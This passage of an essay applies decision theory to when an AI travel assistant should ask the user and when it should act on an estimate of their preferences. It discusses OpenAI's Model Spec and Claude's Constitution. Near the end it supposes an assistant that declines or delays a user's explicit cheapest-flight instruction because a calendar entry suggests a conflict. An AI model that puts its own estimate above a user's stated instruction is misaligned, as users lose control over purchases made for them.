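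Automatic scores can also differ from people's judgements. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people disagreed with 71% of the failures that τ-bench recorded, judging those conversations successful. They also judged a third of its recorded successes to be failures or only partly successful. A test that accepts only one flight may likewise reject another that the traveller would have been happy with.

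Even the people in these studies were playing customers whose wishes were set out in written instructions. They had no real trip at stake and no preferences of their own to discover. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the assistants' ranking changes. For a travel assistant, the most convincing version would recruit people planning trips they are about to take and ask them again when they get home.

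## When to act on an estimate, when to ask

However an assistant learns about a user, at some point it has to buy a ticket, and it will rarely be certain what the user wants. The standard advice from decision theory is to buy the ticket with the highest expected utility, averaged over the posterior:

Expected utility of a ticket = Σ h(β | y) × U(ticket, β)

As before, h(β | y) is the probability that the user has tastes β, given their past choices y. U is what the ticket is worth to someone with those tastes.

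The new user is equally likely to value an hour at $15 or at $60. Flight B costs $80 more than flight A and saves three hours, so it leaves the user $35 worse off at the lower value and $100 better off at the higher one. Buying B gains $32.50 on average, so it is the better guess. But half the time it is a mistake that costs $35, so the expected loss from guessing wrong is $17.50. An answer that revealed which value is correct would avoid that loss, so it is worth $17.50, an amount decision theorists call the value of information.

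The assistant should ask a question when the value of asking exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. If that cost is equivalent to $5, the assistant should ask before the first booking. After the user buys B once, the value of asking falls to about $10, so the assistant should still ask. After a second purchase of B, it falls to about $4, so the assistant should book without asking.

Adaptive surveys choose the question that removes the most uncertainty, which is not always the most valuable one. If flight B cost only $20 more than A, both types of user should buy B. Asking how much the user values an hour would still remove a full bit of uncertainty, but the question would have no value because no answer could change the booking.

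### Home by six

The same calculation works for a hard limit. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability p that the user has to be home by six. If the user does, booking the late flight costs $300 for a new ticket and emergency childcare. If not, booking the early flight wastes $60. Asking a question costs $5, and we assume for now that the user always answers truthfully.

The expected loss is 300p from booking the late flight and 60(1 − p) from booking the early one. These are equal when p is one sixth, so an assistant that cannot ask should book the early flight once p exceeds about 17%. If it can ask, it should do so when both losses exceed $5, which happens when p is between 1/60 and 11/12, or about 2% and 92%.

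| Probability of having to be home | Loss from booking late | Loss from booking early | Cost of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 | $59 | $5 | Book late |
| 5% | $15 | $57 | $5 | Ask |
| 17% | $50 | $50 | $5 | Ask |
| 50% | $150 | $30 | $5 | Ask |
| 90% | $270 | $6 | $5 | Ask |
| 95% | $285 | $3 | $5 | Book early |

The assistant uses the $300 loss assigned to breaking a hard limit to decide how much effort to put into finding out whether the limit exists. The figure is not compensation the user would accept, since no discount would persuade them to take the late flight. If the loss were infinite, the assistant would have to ask about every conceivable limit before every trip.

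Real answers are less reliable. Suppose one in ten users who have to be home forget to mention the school run, and one in five of those who don't say they must be home when they would only like to be there for dinner. Asking then costs $5 plus the expected loss from wrong answers, and is worthwhile only when p is between about 6% and 55%. Asking for the reason as well would reduce these errors.

An answer can also apply to more than one trip. When p is 1%, a question saves only $3 on one trip, but $30 if the answer applies to ten. This is another argument for asking about the reason, since an assistant that has learned about the school run can identify which trips it affects.

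### What overconfidence does

The assistant doesn't need an accurate estimate of p to decide to ask. If it estimates 30% and the true figure is 70%, it still asks and gets the answer. A wrong estimate causes harm when it is close to 0% or 100%, because the assistant then books without asking.

Suppose an assistant starts at 50% and counts every piece of evidence twice, as it might when ten bookings reflect one decision. Double counting squares the odds, so if the evidence supports a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the assistant arrives at 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). It books the late flight, expecting to lose less than $4, when the true expected loss is $30. Over 100 such trips, never asking leaves ten children waiting at school and costs $3,000, whereas asking every time would cost $500.

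This assistant still asks when the true probability is between about 12% and 77%. It skips questions below and above those figures, and the resulting mistakes are much worse at the low end. Language models are likely to have this problem if they give far too narrow a range around their guesses, as Qwen did with the value of time.

A company can correct its assistant's overconfidence if it knows how often the assistant is right. If the assistant estimates a 1% chance that a user has to be home, but one in ten users with that estimate do, it should treat 1% as 10%. To measure this, the assistant has to question some users even when its estimate suggests it doesn't need to.

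### Choosing which question to ask

In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe a program that starts with a prior over the user's utility function, which could come from a population of similar people. The program asks the question with the highest value of information, updates on the answer, and repeats until the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a preset threshold. With a threshold of $5, it would stop asking the flight user about the value of time after the second purchase of B.

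Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole series of questions as a single decision problem, because considering one question at a time can miss something. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models how to act over several steps when one cannot observe something important, here the user's preferences.

For example, suppose a traveller can take the late flight only if a grandparent collects the child and a neighbour provides a lift from the airport. Each has a 40% chance of being free, so there is a 16% chance that both are. Without asking, the assistant should book the early flight, at an expected loss of $9.60. Learning that the grandparent is free would not change this, because a 60% chance of being stranded is still too high. The same is true of asking only the neighbour, so an assistant that looks only one question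 ahead would ask neither. But asking the grandparent, and then the neighbour if the grandparent says yes, costs $7 on average and avoids the whole $9.60 loss.

### When no prior is trustworthy

All these calculations need probabilities, and a new assistant may have none it can trust. It can instead use minimax regret, which doesn't need them. The regret from a ticket is how much worse off the user is with it than with the best ticket for their true preferences. The assistant works out the largest regret each ticket could cause and buys the ticket for which this is smallest.

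Suppose the assistant knows only that the user values an hour at between $15 and $60. The largest possible regret is $35 for flight B and $100 for flight A, so without more information the assistant buys B. It could cut the worst case to $10 by first asking whether the user would pay $60 to save two hours. If the user says yes, they value an hour at $30 or more, and the assistant should buy B, with no possible regret. If the user says no, the assistant should buy A, and the regret is at most $10.

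*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, compares several ways to choose such questions so as to reduce worst-case regret with as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, applies the same criterion to problems in which hard constraints determine which options are possible. This would suit a travel assistant, which could first remove the flights that break a known limit and then compare the rest by regret.

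But minimax regret ignores how likely the worst case is. In the six o'clock example, the largest regret is $300 for booking late, $60 for booking early, and $5 for asking. The assistant would always ask, even if only one user in a thousand had to be home. It would ask about every other limit it could think of, too. The method also depends on the range being wide enough. If the user values an hour at $10, the calculation above understates how much they could lose.

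### Bookings the user can undo

A refundable booking can sometimes replace a question. Suppose the late flight is also available as a refundable ticket for $10 more. The assistant buys it, tells the user that it lands at 19:00, and switches to the early flight if the user objects in time. The expected loss is then:

$10 + p × (1 − r) × $300

Here r is the probability that a user who has to be home notices the problem and objects. The formula assumes that the early flight is still available at the same price.

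With p at 10% and r at 90%, the refundable ticket has an expected loss of $13. That is better than the $30 loss from an ordinary late ticket, but worse than the $5 loss from asking the user. The refundable ticket becomes the best choice when the expected loss from asking rises above $13. For example, if the user is asleep and the fare is likely to rise by $40 before morning, waiting for an answer has a higher expected loss than buying either ticket.

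But few of the users who have to be home may object, since people often accept a default without looking at it. If only 20% of them do (r = 0.2), the expected loss is $34, and the assistant would have done better to buy the ordinary ticket. The message therefore has to show the arrival time prominently, not just confirm that the flight is booked.

Refundable tickets are also useful when users don't yet know the answer. A parent may not find out until next week whether the grandparent is free, so asking today can't settle which flight to book, but a refundable ticket keeps both flights possible.

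### What developers tell their models

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, set out rules close to the reasoning above. When a user's goals were unclear, a model acting on their behalf was supposed to err on the side of "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". It was also supposed to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. OpenAI also warned that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Each question would then make later answers less informative, an effect that the $5 doesn't include.

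One of its examples is a business trip to London that the user wants booked through a saved travel account. Before buying anything, the assistant sends a single message with its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. This checks several guesses while demanding little more of the user than one question would. However, the assistant does not ask when the traveller has to be home. It only invites "corrections or other preferences", so the school run comes up only if the traveller thinks of it.

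OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still regards instructions as normally the best evidence of what people value. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user might regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

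The new version also has rules for memories and other context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes. Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions from the same person or a higher authority. A one-time request does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear and the action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an assistant that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

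Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight on Friday, which lands at 19:00, and their calendar shows a school pickup at 18:00. The assistant puts p at 90%. If it can't reach the user, expected utility favours booking the early flight despite the instruction. Under OpenAI's rule, the calendar is a reason to ask about the flight but not permission to buy a different one. This is sensible if the 90% may be too high, and the user may have already arranged for someone else to collect the child. But if the estimate is right, following the instruction usually leaves a child waiting, so an assistant that can't ask should delay the purchase or buy a refundable ticket.

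Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The changed bank details are arguably one of them, since asking takes little time and the payment could go to a thief. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its guidance on side effects, such as unwanted purchases, which nobody could override before. This change may make little difference in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

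*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, covers unstated wishes more directly. It uses the term "background desiderata" for implicit standards that users might not mention even if asked to describe their goals. For instance, a programmer who wants a bug fixed probably does not want the code rewritten in another language. Claude should take such standards into account and interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should also avoid assuming too much about what the user really wants, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

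Ambiguity alone is a poor guide to when a travel assistant should ask. If p is 5%, the request is hardly ambiguous, because 19 out of 20 users could take the late flight, yet the question is worth three times what it costs. A request for a hotel room may give no hint whether the user wants the second or third floor, but few users would pay $5 to be asked. OpenAI's rule about expensive actions is a better guide because it considers the cost of a mistake.
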